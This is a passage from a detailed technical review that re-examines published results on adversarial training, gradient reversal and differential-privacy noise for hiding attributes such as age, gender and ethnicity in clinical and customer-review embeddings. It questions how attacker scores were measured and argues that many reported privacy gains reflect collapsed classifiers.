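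The ethnicity label was also noisy. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, gives figures for an overlapping set of Oxford patient records. In those figures, about 65% of the pre-pandemic patients not recorded as white had no stated ethnicity. The ethnicity attackers in the 2022 study were therefore probably predicting largely whether a patient's ethnicity was stated.

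The table below measures an attacker's success by how far its AUC is from 0.5, because an attacker that does worse than chance can flip its answers. Taken at face value, the figures can be used to calculate how much privacy each method gained per point of performance lost.

| | ADV | ADV_per |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the attacker's success, age | 23.9 points | 28.5 points |
| Fall in the attacker's success, gender | 15.0 | 17.4 |
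| Fall in the attacker's success, ethnicity | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Average fall | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Main-task AUC lost at Oxford | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| **Privacy gained per point lost, Oxford** | **24** | **37** |
| Average main-task AUC lost at the other hospitals | 0.66 | 3.33 |
| **Privacy gained per point lost, other hospitals** | **25** | **6** |

ADV_per appears to give more privacy per point of performance lost at Oxford, but ADV appears about four times better on this ratio at the other hospitals. The Oxford ratios are unreliable because they divide by a loss that is smaller than its own uncertainty. If ADV_per's true loss there were 1.5 points, its ratio would fall from 37 to 13. The ratios for the other hospitals divide a privacy gain measured at Oxford by losses measured at those hospitals, because the team ran no attackers on outside patients.

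### Attackers that had never seen the protected vectors

Both ratios are also meaningful only if the attacker's failure reflects real privacy, but a transferred attacker can fail just because the new network arranges its vector differently.

Suppose each vector has two units. In Base, unit 1 measures how infected the patient looks, and unit 2 is +1 for patients over 64 and −1 for everyone else. The attacker learns to read age from unit 2. Here is what happens to it on three other networks, if age and infection are unrelated:

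| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | AUC of the old attacker | AUC of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | infection | age | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Units swapped | age | infection | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sign flipped | infection | minus age | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Age truly removed | infection | random noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The old attacker does equally badly on the swapped network, which hides nothing, and on the one that hides age completely. Real networks have many more units, and unit 17 need not play the same role in two networks that started from different random weights. An attacker trained on Base might therefore fail even on a second copy of Base trained from different random weights. The study doesn't report this test, which would have been a useful control. An AUC near 0.5 on the unprotected copy would mean that the low scores are not evidence of protection.

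The study also doesn't report any attacker trained on ADV or ADV_per vectors. The paper says this was meant to keep attackers "blind to the encoding strategy". That is hard to reconcile with its definition of privacy, which concerns an attacker with access to the encoder. The paper also describes an adversary who can see the model and its parameters, and such an adversary could train a new attacker.

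The results therefore show that an attack built on the old network stops working on the new ones, but not how much a new attacker would recover, and we can't use them to rank the two methods on privacy. ADV_per's lower AUC for age (0.47, against 0.57 for ADV) may only mean that its vectors moved further from Base's. The team trained ADV_per for 30 passes at Oxford and the other two for 15, which could by itself have moved the vectors further.

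There is also a reason to think that the true leak of age is larger than 0.47 suggests. In the Oxford figures from Yang and colleagues, the median age was 72 for patients infected in the first wave and 60 for the pre-pandemic ones. Suppose, then, that 60% of infected patients and 45% of uninfected ones were over 64. In a balanced sample, 57% of the older patients would be infected, compared with 42% of the younger ones. If the infection score depends on age only through infection, an intruder who simply ranks patients by that score gets an AUC for age of

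0.5 + (0.57 − 0.42) × (0.857 − 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

The shares are assumptions, but the direction is fairly clear. ADV_per predicts infection well and infected patients were older, so its vectors must contain some information about age that an attacker scoring 0.47 failed to detect.

The gender result for ADV suggests that some information survived there too. With about 1,200 test patients, random guessing would give an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time. ADV's AUC of 0.457 is just below that range, which could happen if a weak gender signal remained but the old attacker's predictions were reversed.

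### What new attackers find in other clinical data

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, ran the kind of test that the COVID-19 study lacks. They trained five types of new attacker on protected vectors (a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and three neural networks) and used the best one's score. One main task was detecting edema, or fluid in the lungs, on chest X-rays, with sex as the protected attribute. Adversarial training lowered the best attacker's AUC from 0.98 to between 0.52 and 0.77, depending on the configuration, and lowered the AUC for detecting edema from 0.840 to between 0.812 and 0.828.

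Adversarial training can hide an attribute from new attackers in medical data, but it can also leave most of the leak, and the developer can't tell which has happened without training those attackers. A new attacker's accuracy on ADV might fall anywhere in a similar range. Parikh and colleagues did not test a perturbation method like ADV_per, so there is even less evidence about that network.

Other medical work has reported better results. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained autoencoder removed sex and age from the vectors of 3D CT scans without hurting the prediction of lung cancer risk. The paper did not test race or location.

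### Did protection hurt some groups more than others?

The Oxford team worried that ADV might generalise poorly to some demographic groups because its discriminators interfere so directly with the hidden layers. They checked by training Base and ADV on patients from one group, such as one gender, and testing them on the other.

| Cross-test | Base AUC | ADV AUC |
|---|---|---|
| f2m | 0.844 | 0.845 |
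| m2f | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| n2w | 0.841 | 0.840 |
| w2n | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| o2y | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| y2o | 0.838 | 0.836 |

The letters stand for female, male, non-white, white, old and young. The paper explains "m2f" as training on women and testing on men, although the name suggests the reverse. The largest difference between the two networks is 0.17 points. ADV detected 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more of the infected patients in every test and raised slightly more false alarms, as a lower cut-off would.

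The team concluded that ADV generalises as well as Base, and in these results it does. But the test is flawed because, when the training data contains only women, the gender discriminator can always predict "female" correctly. Its loss falls to almost zero, so it sends almost no reversed gradient back to the encoder. Each cross-test therefore effectively disables the discriminator whose side effects it is supposed to measure, leaving only the other two active.

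The team didn't run these tests on ADV_per because they thought a method that targets no attribute was less likely to have this problem. But ADV_per was the network that did badly at other hospitals.

A hospital would normally train on everyone, so a more relevant test is to do that and compare the errors for each group.

### Later work by the same group

The group made that comparison in 2023, though by then its aim was fairness rather than privacy. In the paper that supplied the Oxford figures above, Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict COVID-19 while keeping its error rates similar across ethnic groups. Their criterion, equalised odds, requires the network to detect the same share of infected patients in every group and to raise false alarms for the same share of uninfected ones.

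Their discriminator is different from ADV's. It sees only the network's predicted score and the true PCR result, and tries to predict ethnicity from those two numbers. The loss is

L = L_PCR + L_PCR / L_eth − α L_eth,

where L_eth is the discriminator's loss and α plays the role of λ. The middle term is large when the discriminator is doing well, which pushes the network in the right direction early in training, and shrinks later.

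The networks were trained on 115,658 Oxford patients and tested on 72,223 others. The table gives results for the plain network and then the adversarial one. "Spread" is the standard deviation across ethnic groups, in percentage points, so zero would mean equal results for every group.

| Hospital | AUC | Spread in detection rate | Spread in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866, 0.867 | 3.9, 2.2 | 5.7, 5.4 |
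| Portsmouth | 0.867, 0.857 | 4.9, 4.8 | 3.6, 3.6 |
| Birmingham | 0.867, 0.864 | 9.9, 9.8 | 5.1, 3.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.894, 0.894 | 9.6, 9.5 | 10.4, 9.7 |

Performance barely changed. The 95% intervals for the AUC are about ±1 point at Oxford and ±3.5 at Bedfordshire, so the one-point drop at Portsmouth is modest. The fairness gains are also small. Outside Oxford, the spread in detection rates fell by only 0.1 points at each hospital. The paper reports a highly significant difference between the two networks, but it tested for a change in predicted probabilities, which doesn't show that the groups became more equal.

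Yang and colleagues also trained on all four hospital groups together and tried to equalise errors across hospitals. The AUC went from 0.905 (interval 0.892 to 0.917) to 0.902 (0.890 to 0.915), and the spread in detection rates fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points.

Four months later, *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarial training with reinforcement learning, in which the network earns a reward for each correct diagnosis and a larger one for patients from rarer ethnic groups. Across three outside hospitals, adversarial training reduced the spread between ethnic groups in four of six comparisons with a plain network, and reinforcement learning reduced it in five. Adversarial training lowered the AUC by at most one point, while reinforcement learning lowered it by four at Portsmouth (0.834 against 0.875). When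 the task was predicting whether intensive-care patients would be discharged, adversarial training raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.861.

Some of these comparisons rest on very few people. Adversarial training achieved an almost perfect score for equal detection at Bedfordshire, but the research group's earlier paper lists only 36 Black patients there. At the hospital's overall infection rate, about four of them would have been infected, so one more missed case would lower the detection rate for Black patients by 25 percentage points.

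The July paper also gives more believable precision figures. Among patients flagged by the adversarial network, 10.4% were infected at Portsmouth and 9.0% at Birmingham. Those numbers fit the low infection rates there, unlike the 2022 study's figures of over 70%.

Neither paper tests whether an attacker could recover the protected attribute from the hidden vectors. A discriminator that receives only the predicted score and the true result does not train the encoder to remove information that never reaches the score. The test of diverse discriminators on tweets showed that an attribute can fade from the output but remain in the hidden layer. The group has since turned to bias between richer and poorer countries in Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*.

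### Hiding an attribute can make errors less equal

Parikh and colleagues show that privacy and fairness can conflict, although the group's papers treat them as related goals. Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 older patients, 200 of them infected, and 1,000 younger ones, 100 of them infected. If the network's vector contains no information about age, the network must flag the same share of each group, say 150 people in each. It then misses at least 50 of the infected older patients, a quarter of them, and raises at least 50 false alarms among the younger ones.

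The alternative is to hide age only among patients with the same diagnosis, which lets the network flag 200 older and 100 younger patients. This is close to the condition that the equalised-odds discriminator imposes, except that Parikh and colleagues apply it to the whole vector.

Parikh and colleagues compared hiding the attribute completely with hiding it within each outcome, using a method that aligns the groups' vectors directly. They first removed half of the positive cases from one group to widen the gap between the groups. On Dutch census data, hiding the attribute completely raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the main task's AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Hiding it within each outcome left the gap at 0.03 and the AUC at 0.89, but new attackers could still predict the attribute with an AUC of 0.68.

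The conflict was milder on chest X-rays. For edema, trying to remove all information about sex cut the gap in error rates from 0.10 to 0.05 and lowered AUC by one point. The best attacker still scored 0.62, so some of that information remained. But the difference between the sexes in how often a positive prediction was correct doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

COVID-19 patients in Oxford were older than the comparison group, so removing age information from the vector would conflict with predicting COVID-19. ADV lost almost no performance, which could mean that the conflict was mild or that the vector still contained much of the age information.

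### Hiding demographics doesn't hide who was in the data

A hospital may also want to conceal whether someone's record was in the training set. In the Oxford data, knowing that someone's record was included would be enough to suggest that they had been to an emergency department in that area and had a 50% chance of having COVID-19.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested whether removing demographic information makes it harder for an attacker to tell whose data a model was trained on. They sampled 15,000 patients from each of two collections of chest X-rays, turned the images into vectors with existing medical and general image models, and trained 200 small classifiers on random halves of the patients they were auditing. They then measured how well an attacker could tell whether a given patient was in a classifier's training half.

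Patients whose sex, race or age was easier to read from their vectors were no easier to identify as members. In one collection, all 72 associations tested were statistically equivalent to zero. In the other, the only exceptions were for age, where patients whose age was easier to read were slightly harder to identify as members.

Askari and Golnari also removed the attributes with LEACE, a linear eraser. This didn't change membership leakage, but it narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the classifier wrongly declared a sick patient healthy. The size of the classifier affected leakage far more. With vectors from a radiology model, a membership attacker had an AUC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a small neural network trained for 30 passes, although the two classifiers diagnosed patients about equally well (0.772 and 0.766). A hospital that wants both kinds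 of protection would have to test for each separately. To reduce membership leakage, Askari and Golnari suggest using linear classifiers or shorter training.

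## How do the two compare on customer reviews?

*You Are What You Write* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2022) compared five methods on Trustpilot reviews in five languages. In its results, gradient reversal did much better than cross-gradient training, the method in the comparison closest to perturbation-based regularisation. In English, gradient reversal lowered the F1 score for predicting a review's rating from 0.714 to 0.705, while cross-gradient training lowered it to 0.491. The attackers scored the same against both methods, no better than if they had given the same answer for every reviewer.

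The ranking on ratings is probably right. The attacker scores are much weaker evidence, because most of the attackers had stopped using the vector, which can happen for reasons that have little to do with privacy.

### The reviews and the network

The main task was to predict a review's rating from one to five, as in the Trustpilot test by Li and colleagues. The protected attributes were the writer's gender, country and age group (one of three). The data contained 371,236 reviews in Danish, 194,607 in English, 73,154 in Norwegian, 28,755 in German and 23,100 in French, plus a multilingual set of 50,000 drawn equally from the five languages. It included only reviews by writers whose gender and birth year were known. Few people give a birth year (7% of British users and 3% of French ones), so these writers may not be typical customers.

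A pre-trained language model turns each review into a vector, which passes through two layers of 64 units. The result goes to two classifiers, one for the rating and one for a single protected attribute. The English vectors come from seven sources: BERT, multilingual BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2 and two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and Komninos.

Under gradient reversal, the attribute classifier is the discriminator, and Plant and colleagues also report its score as the attacker score. They do not describe training a new attacker on the finished vectors.

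Plant and colleagues also picked a random point among the reviews and used its nearest neighbours as the test set, so the test reviews differ from the training ones. This is a good way to check whether a network generalises, but it can make an attacker look weaker than an intruder would be if their own texts resembled the customers'.

### Laplace noise and the budget ε

Three of the five methods add random noise with a differential privacy guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much anything an outsider sees can depend on one person's data. In the global form, a trusted collector gathers the data and adds the noise afterwards. In the local form, as *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges* (2024) describes, nobody trusts the collector, so the noise goes in before the data leaves its owner. The shop's app would need the local form, which requires, for any two customers A and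 B and any vector v,

P(app sends v, given A) ≤ e^ε × P(app sends v, given B).

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose an intruder is 50% sure that a message came from A rather than B. After seeing the vector, they can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% if it is 1 and 99.3% if it is 5.

The usual way to meet the condition is to add Laplace noise, which has the density e^(−|n|/b) / (2b), where b is the average size of the noise. If the app sends one number between 0 and 1, two customers' numbers differ by at most 1, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Setting b = 1/ε therefore meets the condition. With ε = 0.1, the app adds noise of average size 10 to a number no larger than 1.

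BERT's vector has 768 numbers, and two customers could differ by up to 1 on each of them. The factors multiply, so the limit becomes e^(768/b), and keeping it at e^ε would require b = 768/ε. Plant and colleagues scaled every number to between 0 and 1 and used b = 1/ε, following an earlier method by Lyu and others. Their stated privacy budget of 0.1 is therefore 76.8 in the worst case, which guarantees practically no privacy.

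Maheshwari and colleagues found this error in the earlier method. Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2021) corrected it in *CAPE* for their own earlier experiments. The correction divides the vector by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The L1 distance between two vectors scaled this way is at most 2, so b = 2/ε is enough. The 2022 preprint still describes the old step.

The noise is still very large. Plant and colleagues measured an average distance of 388 between a review's BERT vector and its noisy copy, close to the theoretical value of 10 × √(2 × 768) = 392. A vector of 768 numbers between 0 and 1 can have a length of at most about 28.

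### Metric differential privacy and the hybrid

Metric differential privacy weakens the condition to fit language. It multiplies ε by the distance between two words' vectors, so similar words must be hard to tell apart but very different ones need not be. For each word, the software looks up its vector, adds noise in a random direction and replaces the word with the nearest one in the vocabulary, which is sometimes the original. With ε = 20, if two words are 0.1 apart, their probabilities of being replaced by any given word differ by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7. If they are 1 apart, the limit is about 485 million.

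The guarantee covers individual words, but a customer's age leaks through many small choices across a whole review. The app can disguise each choice a little and still leave the pattern visible. The vectors of the altered reviews also stayed close to the originals, at an average distance of 6.0.

CAPE (Context-Aware Private Embeddings) combines Laplace noise with gradient reversal. It adds the noise to the language model's vector, then uses the reversed gradient to train the layers above. The noise is meant to give every attribute some protection, while the discriminator targets the specified one.

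### The English results

The table gives the rating F1 and the attackers' F1, averaged over the language models. Laplace noise and CAPE have no results for GloVe and Komninos because the noise made rating predictions from those embeddings too poor to measure anything else. The last row is a calculation, explained below, for an attacker that always guesses the most common group.

| Method | Rating | Gender attacker | Location attacker | Age attacker |
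|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.714 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.724 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.705 | 0.376 | 0.649 | 0.449 |
| Cross-gradient training | 0.491 | 0.375 | 0.649 | 0.449 |
| Laplace noise (ε = 0.1) | 0.600 | 0.466 | 0.707 | 0.452 |
| Metric privacy (ε = 20) | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.761 | 0.479 |
| CAPE (ε = 0.1) | 0.493 | 0.407 | 0.649 | 0.388 |
| *Constant guess* | | *0.375* | *0.649* | *0.449* |

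The two gradient-based methods gave almost identical attacker scores for every language model, which Plant and colleagues found remarkable. All 21 scores under cross-gradient training are 0.375, 0.649 or 0.449, depending on the attribute, and all 21 under gradient reversal are within 0.003 of those values. The researchers suggest that training suppresses cues about writing style, which makes the vectors less varied.

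There is a simpler explanation. Suppose a share p of the reviewers belongs to the largest group and the attacker names that group for everyone. Its precision for the group is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 there is 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 for every other group is zero. Averaging over the groups, weighted by their size, gives

weighted F1 = p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p).

Another row of results gives the shares. To check their set-up, Plant and colleagues attacked vectors from their own small network, which used no language model. Those attackers had accuracies of 0.537 for gender, 0.755 for location and 0.599 for age, and exactly the F1 scores at issue. The formula converts these accuracies to F1 scores of 0.375, 0.650 (0.649 after allowing for rounding) and 0.449. So each attacker on the protected vectors almost certainly gave the same answer for everyone.

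### What a collapsed attacker shows

If the vector holds no information about the protected attribute, an attacker should do no better than a constant guess. Gradient reversal may have removed that information, but the score comes from the discriminator, and a new attacker can recover the attribute even when the discriminator cannot, as Elazar and Goldberg showed with tweets.

A classifier can also give everyone the same answer while the vector still holds a good deal of information, especially when one group is large. Suppose 755 of 1,000 reviewers are British, and the vector splits the 1,000 into two equal halves, with 475 British reviewers in the first and 280 in the second. "British" is the best single guess in both halves, so the attacker always answers "British" and gets the constant-guess score. Someone looking for foreign reviewers would still do well to search the second half, where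 44% are foreign, compared with 5% in the first. F1 on the final answers misses this leak completely, but the AUC, which measures ranking, would be 0.76.

Cross-gradient training raises a further doubt, because Shankar and colleagues designed it to leave signals about the attribute usable. An attacker that collapses on all seven language models under it has probably failed to learn. Plant and colleagues trained the attribute classifier partly on inputs moved by five times the gradient towards a wrong answer, which may have ruined its training. They tried no other step size in the comparison.

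It is also unclear which method produced these results. In cross-gradient training, the rating classifier learns from reviews altered with the attribute classifier's gradient, and vice versa. In the preprint's printed algorithm, each classifier instead trains on reviews altered with its own gradient, which for the rating classifier amounts to perturbation-based regularisation. The prose describes the crossed version, so this may be a slip in the write-up. If the code matches the printed algorithm, though, the 0.491 and the 22-point loss both come from a perturbation that doesn't target any protected attribute.

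Some attackers score below the constant guess because they name the wrong group too often, and the preprint treats these scores as even better privacy. CAPE's average for age is lower than gradient reversal's because three of its five models scored 0.339, 0.278 and 0.424, where always naming the largest age group would have given 0.449.

Plant and colleagues varied the attacker's size from one layer to five and from 50 units to 500, on BERT vectors protected by CAPE. At 17 of the 20 sizes, the gender attacker scored 0.375, which is the score for always naming the more common gender. Its lowest scores, 0.293 and 0.294, count in the preprint as a 56% reduction, the best in the test. An attacker that always names the less common gender (46.3% of reviewers) gets 2 × 0.463² / 1.463 = 0.293. The two attackers with the lowest scores had settled on that answer, and nothing suggests that they had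 learned less than the others. Plant and colleagues conclude that an attacker's complexity matters little, but enlarging a classifier that ignores its input can't test that.

### Doubts about the unprotected scores

The scores before protection are odd too. Gender has two values, age three and location five, and some should be much easier to predict than others. But attackers on the unprotected English vectors score almost the same on all three, with 0.737, 0.749 and 0.746 respectively for BERT and 0.765, 0.771 and 0.773 for RoBERTa. In the four other languages, the age attackers score between 0.30 and 0.45 and the location attackers above 0.98.

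The same even pattern appears in the multilingual set, where the nine unprotected attacker scores average 0.615, exactly the F1 that Plant and colleagues report for predicting ratings on that set. Rating scores may have ended up in the attacker columns by mistake. This is only a guess, and the English averages match less well (0.722 for the attackers, 0.714 for ratings). But in the test of attacker sizes, the unprotected gender attack on BERT scores between 0.646 and 0.685, well short of 0.737.

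The unprotected English rating F1 of 0.714 also conflicts with a separate list of unprotected scores for each of the seven language models, where the best is 0.685 and the average is 0.656. If the lower figures are right, gradient reversal's 0.705 would be a gain, not a one-point loss. Either way, gradient reversal does little harm to rating prediction, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found on reviews from the same website.

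### Cross-gradient training and location in the multilingual set

On the multilingual set, cross-gradient training raised the location attacker's F1 from 0.598 to 0.859 with multilingual BERT, from 0.612 to 0.768 with a multilingual sentence encoder and from 0.638 to 0.749 with multilingual RoBERTa. Laplace noise also raised it with two of the three models. Gradient reversal lowered all three scores, two of them to about 0.44, which seems to be the score for always guessing the same location.

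Plant and colleagues suggest that the perturbations push the languages' clusters of vectors further apart, making them easier for the attacker to separate. This could be part of the explanation, since location here means country, and a review's language nearly determines its country. In each of the French, German, Danish and Norwegian sets, about 99% of the reviews came from a single country. An attacker that only recognised the language and named its usual country would be right about 95% of the time on an equal mix of all five sets.

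Attackers on the unprotected vectors scored around 0.6. Either they were very poor attackers, or those figures are rating scores in the wrong column. In both cases the "before" figure is little evidence of what an intruder could do, and attacker accuracy may not have risen after cross-gradient training. Still, an attacker scored up to 0.859 on vectors from a method meant to protect the writer, 42 points above the constant guess. If the attribute classifier's gradient reaches the shared layers with its sign unchanged, training would encourage those layers to record the country.

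Metric privacy shows a related effect in English, where location F1 rose for all seven language models, by 4.6 points on average. Swapping words at random can't add information about where the writer lives, so the attackers on the original reviews were weaker than they could have been. A better attacker on those reviews would have scored at least as high as the one on the altered reviews.

### Other languages

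The rating F1 in the other sets follows the English pattern:

| Reviews | No protection | Gradient reversal | Cross-gradient | Laplace noise | Metric privacy | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.574 | 0.564 | 0.362 | 0.411 | 0.575 | 0.369 |
| German | 0.613 | 0.599 | 0.450 | 0.468 | 0.612 | 0.416 |
| Danish | 0.534 | 0.516 | 0.317 | 0.416 | 0.529 | 0.368 |
| Norwegian | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.424 | 0.441 | 0.551 | 0.424 |
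| Multilingual | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.484 | 0.440 | not tested | 0.416 |

Gradient reversal lowers the rating score by at most 2.5 points, while cross-gradient training lowers it by 13 to 22. In Norwegian, cross-gradient training and CAPE have the same score to three decimals, which suggests that both rating classifiers were also predicting the same rating for every review. Outside English, metric privacy barely lowers the rating score, but it also hides almost no protected information. In German, the average gender attacker scored 0.647 before it was applied and 0.656 after.

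Plant and colleagues report that gender is easier to recover in German than in English, by about 20% on average across the methods, and link this to German grammar. The gender balance of the test sets explains the gap better. About 66% of the German test reviewers seem to belong to one gender, compared with 54% of the English ones, so an attacker that always guesses the majority gender scores 0.528 in German and 0.375 in English. Without protection, the German attackers did worse than the English ones.

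The reviews labelled Norwegian may actually be Danish. The data covers reviewers in the UK, the US, France, Germany and Denmark, but not Norway, and nearly all of the "Norwegian" reviewers share one country. Written Danish and Norwegian look very alike, so automatic language detection most likely mislabelled Danish reviews. If so, the comparison covers four languages.

*You Are What You Write* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2025), the journal version, reports that protection works better on larger and more complex language models. In the preprint, the evidence for this in English is an average fall in the gender attacker's score of about 25% for ALBERT (11 million parameters), 30% for BERT (109 million), 32% for GPT-2 (117 million) and 39% for RoBERTa (125 million). BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa are nearly the same size. Under gradient reversal and cross-gradient training, the attacker does no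 better on any of the four models than always guessing the same gender. The averages differ mostly because the attacker's score also collapsed under noise for some models, such as RoBERTa (0.375), but not for others, such as ALBERT (0.646).

### The first test of CAPE

The 2021 paper that introduced CAPE reports F1 as well as accuracy, which makes it easier to spot a classifier that always predicts the same class. Plant and colleagues used 50,000 English reviews from the UK, represented as BERT vectors, with six equal age groups and five large map squares for location. Each table cell gives accuracy, then F1. The rating figures are averages over the runs for the three attributes, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 1 throughout.

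| Method | Rating | Location attacker | Gender attacker | Age attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.818, 0.774 | 0.853, 0.785 | 0.659, 0.762 | 0.234, 0.210 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.820, 0.771 | 0.846, 0.783 | 0.632, 0.752 | 0.188, 0.098 |
| Laplace noise | 0.744, 0.635 | 0.852, 0.783 | 0.605, 0.754 | 0.179, 0.054 |
| CAPE | 0.746, 0.637 | 0.844, 0.780 | 0.603, 0.751 | 0.177, 0.053 |

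Noise looks like a very poor trade when measured by F1, because it lowered the rating prediction score by about 14 points and barely lowered the scores of the gender and location attackers. The accuracy figures show a different result.

With the noise added, the rating classifier predicted the same rating for every review, presumably the most common one. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have an F1 of 2 × 0.744² / 1.744 = 0.635 at an accuracy of 0.744, and 0.637 at 0.746, exactly as reported. The classifier's failure is unsurprising given the size of the corrected noise. The absolute values of the 768 numbers in the vector add up to 1, so they average about 0.0013, while the noise has a scale of b = 2/0.1 = 20, about 15,000 times larger.

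The location attacker had no predictive skill for protection to remove. Even without protection, its accuracy of 0.853 and F1 of 0.785 fit a constant guess, probably because one map square held 85% of the reviewers. The figures Plant and colleagues report don't support their claim that an attacker can predict location effectively, or their suggestion that local words such as "lush" reveal it, though they don't rule out either for smaller areas.

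The noise did remove the gender attacker's advantage. The attacker's F1 after the noise, computed for the larger gender alone, fits 2p/(1 + p) with p = 0.605. If p is that gender's share of the data, the attacker beat a constant guess by about 5 points of accuracy without protection, gradient reversal halved that lead, and noise removed it. F1 fell by less than a point because always guessing the larger gender already scores 0.754. The age attacker had a similar lead before protection and also ended at a constant guess. Noise at ε = 0.1 therefore hid gender and age, but also the rating that the network was built to predict.

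The CAPE abstract reports a gain of about 3% over the best existing method. That figure fits the results from before the correction, which the paper keeps in an appendix. In those results, adding the discriminator to the noise lowered the gender attacker's F1 from 0.755 to 0.733 and the location attacker's from 0.781 to 0.756. With the corrected noise, adding the discriminator lowers each score by 0.003.

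### Changing the budget

The 2021 paper also varied ε from 0.01 to 1 and concludes that a smaller budget gives more privacy but lower accuracy. The rating accuracies were 0.741, 0.747, 0.744 and 0.749, with F1 scores of 0.631, 0.639, 0.635 and 0.641. These F1 scores are all within 0.001 of what always predicting the most common rating would give, so the network had collapsed at every setting. The small differences between the results come from the share of that rating, which varied between test sets.

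Plant and colleagues went further in the preprint, with the lighter noise and budgets up to 100. They attacked gender from BERT vectors with no discriminator pushing back:

| ε | Scale of the noise | Gender attacker's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.660 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.627 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.654 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.662 |
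| 100 | 0.01 | 0.671 |

At ε = 0.5 the attacker is already as good as it was without protection (0.663 for the same size of attacker in the other test). Although the noise has size 2 and the numbers it is added to are below 1, the attacker has 768 of them, and noise averages out. Suppose 100 of the numbers are each 0.2 higher for women, with nothing else varying and equal numbers of men and women. An attacker who adds up those 100 numbers would identify gender 76% of the time at ε = 1, 64% at 0.5 and 53% at 0.1. When the signal is that faint, always guessing the more common gender works about as well as anything else, so the attacker's collapse at 0.1 is more likely to reflect real hiding than its collapse under cross-gradient training.

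The hybrid, CAPE, behaved differently, with rating F1 improving as ε grew while the gender attacker stayed weak. Plant and colleagues conclude that the discriminator still protects gender when the noise no longer does. They therefore recommend the hybrid with λ no higher than 1, since larger values badly damaged rating prediction. But ε = 100 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, and at that level the noise hides nothing from the attacker either. The method is then gradient reversal with a little noise, and its low attacker score again comes from a classifier trained alongside the network.

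## Can training protect attributes that nobody named?

Gradient reversal did best on the Trustpilot reviews, but only for gender, age and country, which the reviewers had stated. Such labels are hard to get. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, attribute this to privacy rules, ethical concerns and the small share of users who state such facts publicly. A shop that collects the labels also creates a privacy risk, because a thief could read customers' ages and ethnic groups directly from the stored data without attacking any vectors.

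The shop may also list the wrong attributes. It could hide age, sex and location when an intruder wants to know which customers are pregnant. Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks*, point out that adding an attribute means retraining the encoder and sending it to every device again. Every censoring method that Song and Shmatikov knew of needed a list of the attributes to hide.

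Some of the methods described so far do not need a list of protected attributes. But the noise that hid gender and age in CAPE also hid the rating. Nobody trained a new attacker on the hospital network that used perturbations.

### Named and unnamed defences in one experiment

Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, tested two defences that use attribute labels and one that doesn't on the same texts. Like Elazar and Goldberg, they criticised Li and colleagues for measuring privacy with the discriminator used in training. They instead froze each trained network, trained a new attacker on its vectors and kept the attacker's most successful version.

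The first defence, multidetasking, is similar to gradient reversal. One discriminator predicts all the private facts at once, and the encoder is trained to make the discriminator assign a high probability to the opposite of each fact. This avoids the vanishing gradient of gradient reversal, because the gradient sent to the encoder is proportional to the probability the discriminator assigns to the right answer. The gradient is therefore largest when the discriminator is confidently right and shrinks as it makes more mistakes.

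Declustering has no discriminator, but it still needs the labels. It picks pairs of training texts and adds this term to the loss:

0.1 × (0.5 − ℓ) × (distance between the two vectors)²

Here ℓ is the share of private attributes on which the writers of the two texts differ. The method aims to push apart the vectors of similar writers, so that no region of the vector space contains mostly, say, older women. The printed formula instead pulls these vectors together, because ℓ is 0 for two writers who match on every attribute, and the loss then falls as their vectors get closer. This is probably an error in the paper, since the method improved privacy in most tests.

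Adversarial generation is the unnamed defence. A second network tries to rebuild the original text from the vector, one character at a time, and the encoder learns to make it fail:

encoder and main classifier: minimise L_task − L_rebuild

L_rebuild = − sum over characters of log P(character | earlier characters, z)

These losses do not include any private facts. Coavoux and colleagues hope that the vector will keep only what the main task needs, but Samuelson's digit vectors showed that a vector that resists reconstruction can still leak an attribute. The rebuilding network can also guess many characters from the ones before them, so its loss may depend only weakly on the vector.

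For news articles, the main task was to predict the topic, and the private facts were which of the five most frequently mentioned people each article named. For blog posts, the private facts were the writer's gender and age. Privacy is 100 minus the attacker's F1 score for news, and 100 minus its average accuracy for blogs. Each cell in the last three columns gives the change in main-task accuracy, then the change in privacy, in points.

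| Texts | Accuracy and privacy with no defence | Multidetasking | Declustering | Adversarial generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
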